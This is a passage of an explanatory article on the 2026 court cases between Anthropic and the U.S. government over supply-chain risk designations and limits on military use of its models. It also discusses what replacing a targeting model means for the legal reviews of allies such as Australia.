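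The courts have disagreed, partly because the government used two different laws. Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, while the federal appeals court in Washington refused Anthropic an emergency stay on 8 April. In August the California court ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting the argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), notes that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

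Neither court was deciding whether a language model may control a weapon. American law doesn't forbid it, and Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews. Anthropic was therefore asking for a stricter limit than the U.S. government sets.

The government has good reason to refuse to depend on software that a supplier could switch off during a battle. That risk is a weaker reason to punish a company for a contract term, since the Pentagon can read the term before signing and buy from another supplier. Anthropic's strongest argument is about reliability, because a developer knows more than a general about how its model fails. But a company cannot maintain a restriction alone for long if a competitor will sell a similar model without it.

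Replacing the model also raises the question of whether the software needs a new legal review. The Cove's article uses the dispute to show how a supplier can change while the rules are still being written. An ally that relies on American targeting software may find that the interface is the same but the model is different, with different weaknesses. Australia has no published rule on whether its lawyers must then review the software again.
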